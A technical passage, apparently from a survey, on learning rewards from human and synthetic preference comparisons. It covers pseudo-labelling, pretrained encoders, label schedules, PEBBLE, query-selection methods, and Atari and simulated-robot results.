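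A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction used as a training label. It teaches the model very little if the pair of clips is unchanged, because the model already expects that label. When the model is 99 per cent certain, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the clips' predicted total rewards has a magnitude of only 0.01.

SURF also cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the pair's label. The two stretches can start at different points, but they have the same length because the model adds up rewards over time. For example, a 25-step clip contains six 20-step stretches, so one labelled pair yields 36 slightly different pairs of that length.

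The system computes the pseudo-label from the full clips and then trains on shortened ones, about which the model may be less certain. If the predicted totals differ by 5 for the full clips but by only 2 for the shortened ones, the loss gradient with respect to that difference has size 0.12 instead of 0.007. The model therefore learns to judge part of a clip as it judged the whole. This assumes only that a preference still holds after a small shift in time, which is usually safer than assuming that similar images have similar rewards. The method fails when the cut removes the decisive moment, such as a hit in the last few frames.

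On one robot-arm task, Park and colleagues' SURF agent, which read states rather than images, succeeded almost every time after a few hundred synthetic labels, compared with about half the time for PEBBLE. They also report that SURF improved on a comparison agent when both learned from images of 84 by 84 pixels.

Metcalf and colleagues found more mixed results in a comparison that used state inputs rather than images. With 50 labels, SURF raised the baseline's return from 0.21 to 0.47 on Walker-walk and from 0.35 to 0.55 on Cheetah-run. With 500 labels, it hardly changed the return on Walker-walk and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.56 on Cheetah-run. Pseudo-labels may do harm in such cases because they can repeat the reward model's mistakes but cannot correct them. If the model confidently scores a hand hovering in front of an object as a good grasp, its pseudo-labels will reinforce that error.

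Demonstrations can provide extra labels without further human judgments or reliance on the reward model's predictions. Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the agent's early play with a random clip from an expert's game and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. The first 500 comparisons produced 1,000 extra labels this way. These labels improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, where the agent seldom finds rewards on its own. They worsened results in Breakout because the expert had never used the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

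### Pretraining the encoder

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to start with a pretrained image encoder. Ibarz and colleagues tried layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and also layers with random weights. They report needing slightly fewer labels in a few games, but don't give separate results for the two kinds of layers. Features learned from photographs of animals and vehicles probably help little with a game screen where a torpedo is a few bright pixels.

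Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead pretrained the encoder on recordings of the game itself. Their method, Bayesian REX, begins with a set of demonstrations and some judgements about which are better. The encoder first learns from the demonstrations through self-supervised tasks, in which the recordings themselves supply the right answers, as in REED. Brown and colleagues then freeze it. From that point on, the reward of a screen $s$ is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs $\phi(s)$, and the preferences determine only the weights $w$:

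$$R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$$

If the encoder has 64 outputs, there are 64 weights to learn, about a thousandth as many as in the 2017 reward network. The weighted sum also saves a great deal of computation. The total reward of a demonstration is $w^\top\Phi$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\Phi$ is the sum of the encoder's outputs over all the screens in the demonstration, so the system computes $\Phi$ once per demonstration and never processes those images again.

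Testing a set of weights takes so little computation that Brown and colleagues collect many sets instead of only the best one. Their program makes a small random change to the weights and uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how probable the known preferences would be. It always accepts a change that makes them more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. The weights it passes through form a sample of the reward functions compatible with the preferences. The program can collect 100,000 of them in five minutes on a laptop. If these reward functions give a behaviour different scores, the preferences don't determine how good it is.

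In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier version of the method learned five Atari games from 12 demonstrations each. Its encoder learned from preferences rather than self-supervised tasks. The agents beat the best demonstration in every game except Seaquest. In Space Invaders, they scored about 1,440, compared with 600 for the best demonstration.

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, far fewer than the thousands of labels in the 2017 experiments, but each pair compares long recordings that somebody has to produce. The rankings of these demonstrations also came from the true game scores, so they contained no human mistakes.

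The frozen encoder limits what the reward can express. If its outputs don't distinguish a torpedo from a fish, no choice of weights can reward one and penalise the other, and collecting more preferences won't fix this. The risk is greatest for situations that never occur in the demonstrations.

This risk is smaller for Zhou and Biyik's pretrained encoder, because they adjust it to the first preference labels before freezing it. That training uses 3,000 batches of 16 pairs, so each of the 150 labelled pairs appears about 320 times. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) also describes adjusting a pretrained encoder to preference labels. That encoder had learned to match images with text.

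### Sharing an encoder with the agent

A pixel-based agent already has an encoder, which learns from millions of images without preference labels. Ibarz and colleagues expected the reward model to benefit from this encoder, since both networks have to recognise the same objects, such as submarines and fish. But when they shared weights between the two networks, or copied them from the agent to the reward model, training became unstable.

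They do not say why, but one plausible cause is that each network was changing what the other learned from. The agent's encoder adapts to the current reward. If the reward model uses the same encoder, the rewards it outputs change as the agent learns, and the agent then has to adapt to them. REED avoids this loop because its encoder learns to predict images, and what happens next in the simulator does not depend on the reward.

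In 2025, Cao and colleagues successfully shared an encoder between the agent and the reward model in the image-based version of their Residual Reward Models. The agent's encoder turns each image into 20,000 numbers, which the reward model takes as input. The encoder trains together with the agent, and the preference labels change only the reward model.

Their method also gives the reward a fixed part. It starts with a prior reward $r^0$, a rough guess that exists before training, and uses preferences to learn a correction $r'$:

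$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\left(s,a,r^0(s,a)\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the prior and the correction, but training adjusts only the correction, which always stays between −1 and 1. If a change in the encoder makes the correction temporarily unreliable, the prior still gives the agent some guidance. This may be why sharing the encoder caused less trouble than on Atari, although Cao and colleagues did not test that explanation, and their agent and tasks also differed from those in the Atari experiments.

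They tried three kinds of prior. The simplest was a hand-written rule. The system cannot look up an object's current position from an image, so the rule used only the gripper's position, the object's starting position and the target. It subtracted 1 whenever the gripper left a 20-centimetre-wide corridor running from the gripper to the object and on to the target.

For the second kind, the language model GPT-5 wrote a reward function from a description of the task and the simulator's code. On Button-press, this function rises from −1 to 1 as the gripper moves from its starting point to the target. Such functions can be misleading. The one GPT-5 wrote for the state-based Walker-walk task gives up to half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height, so the correction had to cancel part of the prior before the robot could learn to walk.

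The third kind of prior came from demonstrations. A network learned to distinguish successful recordings from the agent's own behaviour, and its output served as the prior. The agent also started training with the encoder this network had learned.

Cao and colleagues tested the image-based version on Button-press with 5,000 synthetic labels and on Sweep-into with 10,000, running each method ten times. All three priors led to higher success rates than PEBBLE. The demonstration prior led to the highest, close to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

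Only the version with the demonstration prior had a pretrained encoder, so they repeated the experiment with the same encoder for every method. The versions with the hand-written and GPT-5 priors improved and overtook the demonstration version, which still learned quickly. Much of its original lead therefore came from the encoder. PEBBLE still performed poorly, especially on Sweep-into, so a pretrained encoder was evidently not enough when the reward model had to learn the whole task from preferences.

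Agents trained on the hand-written or the GPT-5 prior alone had success rates close to zero, because the corridor and the distance to the target do not specify what the robot should do with the object. The preferences supplied that information, and agents trained with a prior and preferences together solved both tasks.

This result on Sweep-into is much better than REED's, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues measured how often the robot succeeded, and their system received the gripper's exact position, the object's starting position and the target as inputs. A robot with only a camera would first have to find these in the image.

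The pretrained encoder also required many demonstrations, 100 for Button-press and 500 for Sweep-into. An agent that had already learned the task from the true reward produced them, but outside a benchmark a person would have to guide the robot through them. The hand-written prior needs no demonstrations, so it is more practical when somebody can say roughly where the gripper should be.

Cao and colleagues tested smaller numbers of labels only with states as input, not images. When they cut the labels on Button-press from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while the versions with the hand-written prior and the GPT-5 prior stayed at 85 per cent or more. In a window-opening task with the 400 labels from their volunteers, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often with a prior that rewarded moving the gripper towards the handle than with PEBBLE. That robot also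 received exact positions rather than images, so the experiment does not show how many human labels an image-based reward model would need.

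## Choosing the clips and keeping reward and agent in step

The value of a label depends partly on when it arrives. As the agent improves, it spends more time in situations that the early labels do not cover, where the predicted reward is largely guesswork. New labels correct these predictions, but each correction also changes the reward that the agent has been training to maximize.

### When the labels arrive

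For each Atari game, Christiano and colleagues first collected 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play. The reward model went through them 200 times before the agent started learning. This made it less likely that the agent would pick up bad habits from an untrained reward and never lose them. From then on, the rate of new labels fell with the number of steps $T$, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T+5\times10^6}$$

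The labeling rate halved by step 5 million and fell to one eleventh of its initial value by the end of a 50-million-step run. In robotics, a quarter of the labels were for clips from the untrained agent, and the rate halved after 2 million steps. A falling rate gives the agent a usable reward early and leaves some labels for the situations it reaches later.

Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula in 2018. When they had demonstrations, their first 500 pairs of clips came from an agent already trained on those demonstrations, so even the earliest clips showed some purposeful play. Under the formula, the labeling rate for the other 6,300 pairs would start at about 53 per 100,000 steps and fall to about 5, with half of those labels arriving within the first 12 million steps.

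Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent and the reward model in 500 alternating rounds. In each round, the agent took 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed, and then the reward model trained on 6,250 batches of labelled pairs. A synthetic labeller answered after every round, but people labelled only about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. The agent therefore took about 1.2 million steps between human labelling sessions and may already have dropped some of the behaviour in the clips.

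Old labels can also outweigh new ones. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that it would adapt quickly when the agent's behaviour changed. If labelling kept to the schedule, the buffer at the end of a 5,500-label run contained nothing from roughly the first seven million steps. But a model trained this way may no longer give early mistakes low reward, and the agent could then return to them. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled them uniformly, so the early labels stayed in use, but the 50 or so labels from the last million steps made up less than one per cent of the final training data.

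Changing the reward model during training seems to do little harm in itself. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The fixed reward did not lead to significantly better play than a changing one in any of the nine games. It led to much worse play in three of them, because the agents exploited errors in the reward that nobody was correcting any more.

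### Learning algorithms for a changing reward

Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for robotics. Both methods learn from fresh play scored by the current reward model and then discard that play, so outdated rewards do not stay in the training data. TRPO makes only small changes to the policy at each step, which is usually enough to keep the agent trying different actions. This may not be enough when the reward changes, because an agent that has settled on one way of moving has to start experimenting again. They therefore gave TRPO a bonus for varied actions, which was the only setting they adjusted.

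However, discarding experience is wasteful. Ibarz and colleagues used a DQN agent, which estimates the return from each action and keeps learning from a replay buffer of up to a million past steps. The current reward model rescores the images whenever the agent draws a batch of steps to learn from, so the buffer stores no rewards.

They compared their scores with those from 2017. Both columns are for agents trained on synthetic labels without demonstrations.

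| Game | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels (2017) | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Reward learning evidently works with either kind of algorithm. The scores don't show which one handles a changing reward better, because each also suits different games. In Enduro, for example, the policy-gradient agent has difficulty even with the true reward, because it rarely passes another car by chance.

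Scoring old experience again does not immediately correct the agent's value estimates, so the agent partly follows the old reward for a while. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for every step of some steady behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a revised model gives 0.5 per step, the correct return is 50. But the agent updates its estimate by adding the new reward to its discounted estimate for the next step, which is still based on the old reward, and this gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5. Each round of updates removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds.

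### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combines stored experience with a better start to training. Its agent uses SAC, an algorithm that learns both a policy and estimates of return from a replay buffer. The buffer stores a predicted reward with each step, and the system recalculates them all whenever the reward model changes. In the walking and running tasks, this happens every 20,000 steps, after a session of up to 140 comparisons.

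The improved start addresses the first batch of clips. An agent acting at random reaches few situations, and people find its incoherent movements hard to judge. For the first 10,000 steps, Lee and colleagues therefore use no labels and reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ in the buffer. If a robot has fallen on its back many times, the buffer already holds many similar states, so falling again earns little reward. To keep earning reward, the robot has to find new postures and movements, which provide more varied clips for the first comparisons.

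With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk. A modern version of the 2017 method, built on PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues tested the two additions separately on Quadruped-walk. Relabelling improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on a replay buffer.

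### When the stored experience consists of images

PEBBLE's agents received lists of numbers, which take much less memory to store than images. A million Walker-walk observations of 24 numbers each take up about 0.1 gigabytes. A million greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels take up 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel, or 28 gigabytes if each entry stores its own stack of four images.

Each new reward also requires a pass through a convolutional network, so the timing of these passes affects how many are needed. The Atari agent of Ibarz and colleagues learns from 32 stored steps after every four steps of play. Scoring them on demand takes at least eight passes per step of play, while rescoring a full buffer every 100,000 steps would take ten. With larger batches, rescoring the buffer can take far fewer passes than scoring on demand. Lee and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for walking and running.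 If an image-based agent learned from one such batch per step, scoring on demand would take 1,024 passes per step, whereas rescoring a million stored images every 20,000 steps would average 50.

The exploration reward is harder to transfer because distance between raw images is a poor measure of novelty. A new background changes thousands of pixels, but a torpedo about to hit the submarine changes only a few. An agent rewarded for pixel distance could therefore spend its time looking for new scenery. The distance would have to be measured between encoder outputs, and it would be meaningful only if the encoder captured the details that matter in the game.

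### Pairs on which the networks disagree

An agent produces far more clips than anyone can compare. To choose among them, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed. They trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and had each network predict the person's choice for every pair. The person then compared the pairs for which the three predictions had the highest variance. The idea is that the networks disagree about pairs where the existing labels don't determine the answer. The agent's reward was the average of the three networks' normalised outputs.

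Lee and colleagues mostly used entropy instead, which is highest when the predicted probability is closest to one half. Zhou and Biyik use information gain, the amount that the answer is expected to reveal about which network is right. If $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$, $\bar p$ the average prediction, and $H$ the entropy in bits, then for $M$ networks

$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

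The table applies the three measures to invented predictions for four pairs of clips.

| Predicted probability of choosing the left clip | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Entropy is the same for the first two pairs, but all the networks predict even odds for the first, so the answer to it would not support any network over the others. Variance and information gain are both higher for the second pair. Of the last two pairs, variance is slightly higher for the one the networks predict to be nearly even, while information gain is much higher for the one where they predict a clear answer with differing confidence. A person can probably answer the latter pair more reliably.

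Choosing pairs by uncertainty has had mixed results. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling did worse than random choice on some tasks. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice. Because the ensemble also slowed the reward model's updates, they used a single network and picked clips at random. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy both beat random choice on Quadruped-walk but not on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run. In their robot-arm tasks, the sampling method made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but uncertainty generally helped on the harder tasks.

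### Why an uncertain pair can be a poor question

Ideally, the system would choose the pair with the highest expected value of information, meaning the pair whose label is expected to most improve the agent's behaviour. This is impractical to compute because it requires predicting how the agent would behave after training on each possible answer. Uncertainty, which measures what the reward model has yet to learn, is a substitute, but it fails when the networks disagree about something unimportant to the agent's behaviour. In Seaquest, for example, they might differ widely over a submarine stuck in a corner that the agent has already learned to avoid. A label would settle the disagreement without changing how the agent plays.

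Other uncertain pairs are hard for the person to judge. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clip in which the robot hardly moves. The system may select it because the prediction is uncertain, but the clip reveals little about the task and may lead to a wrong label. Entropy sampling is especially prone to choosing hard pairs because, if the reward model is accurate, a prediction near one half means the two clips are about equally good, so people will often guess. Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that mistakes on such pairs can be particularly damaging.

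Selecting clips by ensemble variance can also miss those that most need human labels. The networks have the same design and learn from overlapping labels, so they may all make the same mistake. If all three predict similarly high rewards for a hand hovering in front of an object, the variance is low and the system is unlikely to show that behaviour to a human.

### Clips with clear and different movements

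SENIOR selects pairs by how the robot moves, without using the reward model. It draws random pairs from the replay buffer and estimates how tightly the robot's hand positions cluster within each clip, since tight clusters mean the hand stayed in one place. It keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the most movement, finds the main direction of movement in each clip, and selects the pairs whose directions differ most.

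The agent also earns a bonus for moving its hand to positions that are common in the preference data but that it has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks over time. RUNE, an older method, instead gives a bonus wherever the reward networks disagree. In a door-locking task, Ni and colleagues found that their agent concentrated on the area around the lock within 200,000 steps, while the RUNE agent did not clearly do so.

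In tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 250 labels for four of them and 1,000 for the other two, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53 to 86 per cent. Adding it to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimates of return fit the preferences, raised the rate from 54 to 97 per cent. The best competing method reached 70 per cent. QPA, which tries to avoid irrelevant questions by taking clips from the agent's recent experience, reached 53 per cent, the same as PEBBLE. Adding only SENIOR's clip selection or only its exploration bonus also improved on MRN.

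These gains are large, but they don't confirm that the selected clips are easier for people to compare, because a program answered every comparison from the true reward. The program can compare clips of a motionless robot as easily as clips of a moving one, so the selected clips must have been more useful to the reward model for some other reason, perhaps because a moving hand is more likely to affect the door or window. The gains could be larger with human labellers.

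A weakness of the formula is that it can count two clips of the same movement as very different. The main direction comes from a statistical method that finds the axis along which the hand's positions vary most, but doesn't determine which way the hand moved along it. The two clips can therefore receive opposite directions unless the program fixes the sign.

A robot with a camera usually also has joint sensors that the system could use to calculate the hand's position, so SENIOR could work with an image-based reward model. An Atari game has no such measurement. The preference for movement would also be unhelpful in tasks where the robot has to hold something still.

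### Uncertainty without an ensemble

Training several networks to measure uncertainty is expensive. PreferenceEKF, the method that Zhou and Biyik introduced in 2026, keeps track of a whole range of plausible networks instead. It begins by training one network on a few labelled pairs and recording how the weights change. From this record it calculates 200 directions in which the weights can vary together. Any network in the range is then

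$$\theta=Az+\theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the network after this first training, $A$ contains the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers stating how far to move along each. Describing how uncertain the weights are, and how their errors are related, takes a table with a row and a column for each weight. For a small network with 4,000 weights the table has 16 million entries. For $z$ it has 40,000.

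After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates the best guess for $z$ and the uncertainty around it. This filter is a standard tool for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The guess moves in proportion to the difference between the label and the predicted probability, and it moves further in directions that are still uncertain. The filter uses each label only once. The system can then draw 100 networks from the range and use them to calculate the information gain for each candidate pair.

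On 12 state-based tasks with 60 labels each, after 8 for the initial training, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out synthetic labels better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times as fast. Choosing pairs by information gain rather than at random helped the ensemble considerably, but the improvement for PreferenceEKF was small and not statistically significant. PreferenceEKF did no better with pairs chosen by variance or entropy than with random pairs. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods compared gained from choosing its pairs. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the labellers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single person can't represent.

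A clip of ten colour images contains 211,680 numbers, too many for the filter to handle directly. In the pixel tests it therefore works on the averaged outputs of the ResNet18 encoder, after the encoder has been adjusted using the 150 initial labels. Zhou and Biyik increased the number of directions from 200 to 500 and chose them at random. PreferenceEKF matched the ensemble, but actively choosing pairs beat random selection on only some of the three tasks and had a modest advantage overall.

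When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the state-based rewards, all the methods led to similar performance, so better label predictions did not produce better agents. Their labels and training data also came from fixed recordings, so the experiments do not test what happens when the agent's behaviour changes. The filter might help in that case because it adds a little uncertainty before each update, which keeps the model responsive to new labels. This also gradually reduces the influence of old labels, which the 3,000-label buffer removed abruptly.

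### Clips of things that never happened

All of these methods select clips from what the agent has already done. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead generates new clips with a learned simulator. Its method, ReQueST, first records an agent acting at random. In Car Racing, a driving game seen from above, one network learns to compress each 64-by-64 colour image to 32 numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. Another learns to predict how those numbers change after each action. Together, the two networks can generate videos of drives the agent never made.

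The system then searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the clip would be, $p$ is its probability according to the simulator, and $\lambda$ determines how realistic it has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$. One looks for disagreement among four reward networks and another for situations unlike those already labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that all the networks wrongly consider good. The last looks for the lowest predicted reward, to find examples of failure.

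A simulated user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In Car Racing, a step is good if the car drives onto a new stretch of road and unsafe if it leaves the road. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons between clips could in principle replace these labels. After training, the agent uses the simulator to plan 50 steps ahead.

ReQueST learned a better reward for Car Racing than methods that showed the user real drives, which rarely included unsafe situations. It also did much better than choosing random drives from the simulator, so the search helped. Leaving out the clips with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, because without them the reward model was trained on too few examples of the car leaving the road.

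ReQueST's most dramatic result comes from a simple navigation task that uses exact positions instead of images. Its agent always avoided a trap that caught the other agents 75 per cent of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that the other methods would almost never encounter the trap during training. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

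Images made the search harder. When the system could choose the compressed images freely, it produced incomprehensible clips, even with a strong penalty for unrealistic ones. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real image and let the simulator generate the rest. The labels can therefore cover only situations that the simulator has learned to generate, and they say the method's main practical limitation is the difficulty of learning such a simulator in complex visual environments. Collecting the recordings to train it may also take the agent into the unsafe situations that synthetic clips are supposed to avoid, although the same simulator can then be reused for many tasks.

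## What agents trained on people's choices have learned to do

Most research on this method uses a program to answer the comparisons, because people are slow and expensive. Far fewer experiments have trained an image-based agent on people's choices. The Atari experiments of 2017 and 2018 are among the few that compare human labels, synthetic labels and the true score, so they remain useful although their agents are long out of date.

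### Seven Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used the seven games from Mnih and colleagues' 2013 work: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In each game they trained one agent on 5,500 human labels. For comparison, they trained three agents on each number of synthetic labels they tested and three on the real score.

Christiano and colleagues write that their Atari experiments used 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference repeats these numbers. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the robotics experiments used the same numbers and the passage goes on to discuss Atari results with 3,300 synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2017 study, list its Atari scores under 5,500 and 3,300 labels.

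With synthetic labels, the BeamRider and Pong agents matched or came close to agents trained on the game score, even with 3,300 labels. The Seaquest and Q\*bert agents learned more slowly but eventually came close too. The Space Invaders and Breakout agents never matched the score-trained agents, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and reached 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

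In most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40 per cent fewer. Reducing the number of synthetic labels from 5,500 to 3,300 did not change scores in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, but lowered them from 1,200 to 800 in Seaquest and from 13,000 to 5,000 in Q\*bert.

Q\*bert is also the game where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Confusing clips may be one reason. The drop with fewer synthetic labels suggests that Q\*bert may also need more good labels than the other games, so the same share of bad ones would do more damage. Bad luck could also explain the result, since each game had only one run with human labels.

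In Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices did much better than the agent trained on the game's score. The agent rarely passes another car by chance, so training on the score made little progress, and synthetic labels based on the score had the same problem. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it had managed a single pass.

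The advantage of human labels in Enduro reflects the learning algorithm as much as the labels. Christiano and colleagues note that the result was comparable to what DQN achieves with the real score. A year later, the DQN agent of Ibarz and colleagues reached 1,600 points with synthetic labels alone. Human labels had made up for the earlier agent's poor exploration, and the DQN agent explored well enough not to need that help. Human labels also clearly beat synthetic ones for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with state-based input, where the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips of the robot standing upright.

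### A goal the game does not score

Matching a score is only a test of the method, since anyone who has the score can train on it directly. Christiano and colleagues also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, a behavior the game has no score for.

Training an agent to drive alongside other cars took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. At three to five seconds per comparison, the labelling would take between one and two hours. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. Christiano and colleagues don't give a cause, but the reward model was probably trained on too few labelled clips with the new scenery.

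The evidence for this behaviour is a video and a description, because there was no ground-truth reward to measure it with. The researchers gave the labels themselves, so the experiment does not show that a contractor could have taught the same behaviour. In a public reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind work, a programmer did use human labels to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars, but trained the Pong agent on synthetic labels.

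In the best-known result from the 2017 study, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 labels and less than an hour of training. A second robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels. Both agents received exact positions and velocities, so only the people labelling the clips relied on images.

### Nine games with demonstrations

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. For demonstrations, they used existing recordings of an expert game tester.

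Before any reward learning, the agent trains on the recordings of expert play. It estimates a value for every action, and an extra loss pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The recordings stay in the replay buffer permanently, while the agent's newer experience gradually replaces its older experience. The reward model learns from clip comparisons as usual, with up to 6,800 labels. Some runs also used automatic labels that rank an expert's clip above a clip from the agent's early play.

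A label covers two clips of 25 steps, so the full schedule covers at most

$$6{,}800\times 2\times 25=340{,}000$$

steps, or 0.68 per cent of a run of 50 million, for about nine hours of labelling. The demonstrations took much less. Played at 15 steps a second, they last between 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

The table gives average scores. Both groups of agents had the same demonstrations. The learned-reward agents also had 6,800 synthetic labels and automatic labels, while the true-reward agents had the game score.

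| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

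Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In Seaquest they scored only 4 per cent as much, because they never learned to surface. The true-reward agents also fell far short of the expert in five games, so the learned reward can't be the only cause of the gap. Ibarz and colleagues call the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro. The average Breakout score was also above the expert's, but scores varied greatly between runs, depending on whether the agent learned to tunnel behind the wall.

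Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels made no difference in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. A fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. In games like these, half an hour of an expert's time evidently helps more than several hours of comparisons.

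Comparisons were just as necessary as demonstrations. An agent that only imitated the expert did poorly in most games, and in six of the nine it scored lower than the combined method, even when that method had the fewest labels. The exception was Private Eye, where imitation was hard to beat and comparisons seriously hurt performance unless they were used with the automatic labels.

A weak demonstrator can also hold the agent back. In Enduro, where the expert averaged 641, the agents without demonstrations reached 1,600, more than the 1,200 in the table. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the pressure to imitate the expert during training. This improved performance in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent still depended on the expert.

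### Human labels against synthetic ones

All the scores in that table come from synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to label clips for agents that had demonstrations but no automatic labels. They ran this once with the full label schedule and once with half of it. Human labels led to better play than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. The difference was small in most games, but agents trained on human labels played clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In those three, the contractors partly rewarded what they thought would help, such as hitting the ball, instead of what scored points.

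The other cause was human error. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were wrong, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge.

A plausible reason is that so many labels in that game are ties. If only 5 per cent of 6,800 pairs contained a rewarded event, there would be 340 useful labels. A labeller who got 7 per cent of all pairs wrong would produce 476 false labels, mostly preferences between two clips in which nothing happened. In a game with frequent rewards, useful labels would far outnumber those 476 errors.

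The most thorough comparison since then is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). People watched videos of a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run, but the agent and the reward model received exact quantities instead of video. The study therefore isolates the effect of the labeller from the difficulty of learning from pixels.

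Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became its label. Altogether, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgments. Each training run used 1,000 of the resulting labels. In the first round, the crowd and the program labelled the same clips for all three tasks. The table shows the share of those labels that matched, followed by normalised returns over ten runs.

| Task | Agreement, first round | After first round: people | After first round: program | After last round: people | After last round: program |
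|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agreement of 58 to 75 per cent can't be compared directly with the error rate in Atari, which looks much better, because the two figures measure different things. In that round, the crowd declared many ties, but the program declared none because two clips almost never have exactly the same total reward. Each tie counts as a disagreement, although it may be the more sensible answer when both clips show a robot flailing on the ground. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties are why people's labels led to better results early on. Forcing a preference between two nearly worthless clips teaches the reward model a distinction that hardly matters.

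A ratio near 1 in the early figures for running doesn't mean that the robot could run. The agents being compared had trained for only 20,000 steps after the first round, when even the one with the true reward had presumably learned little.

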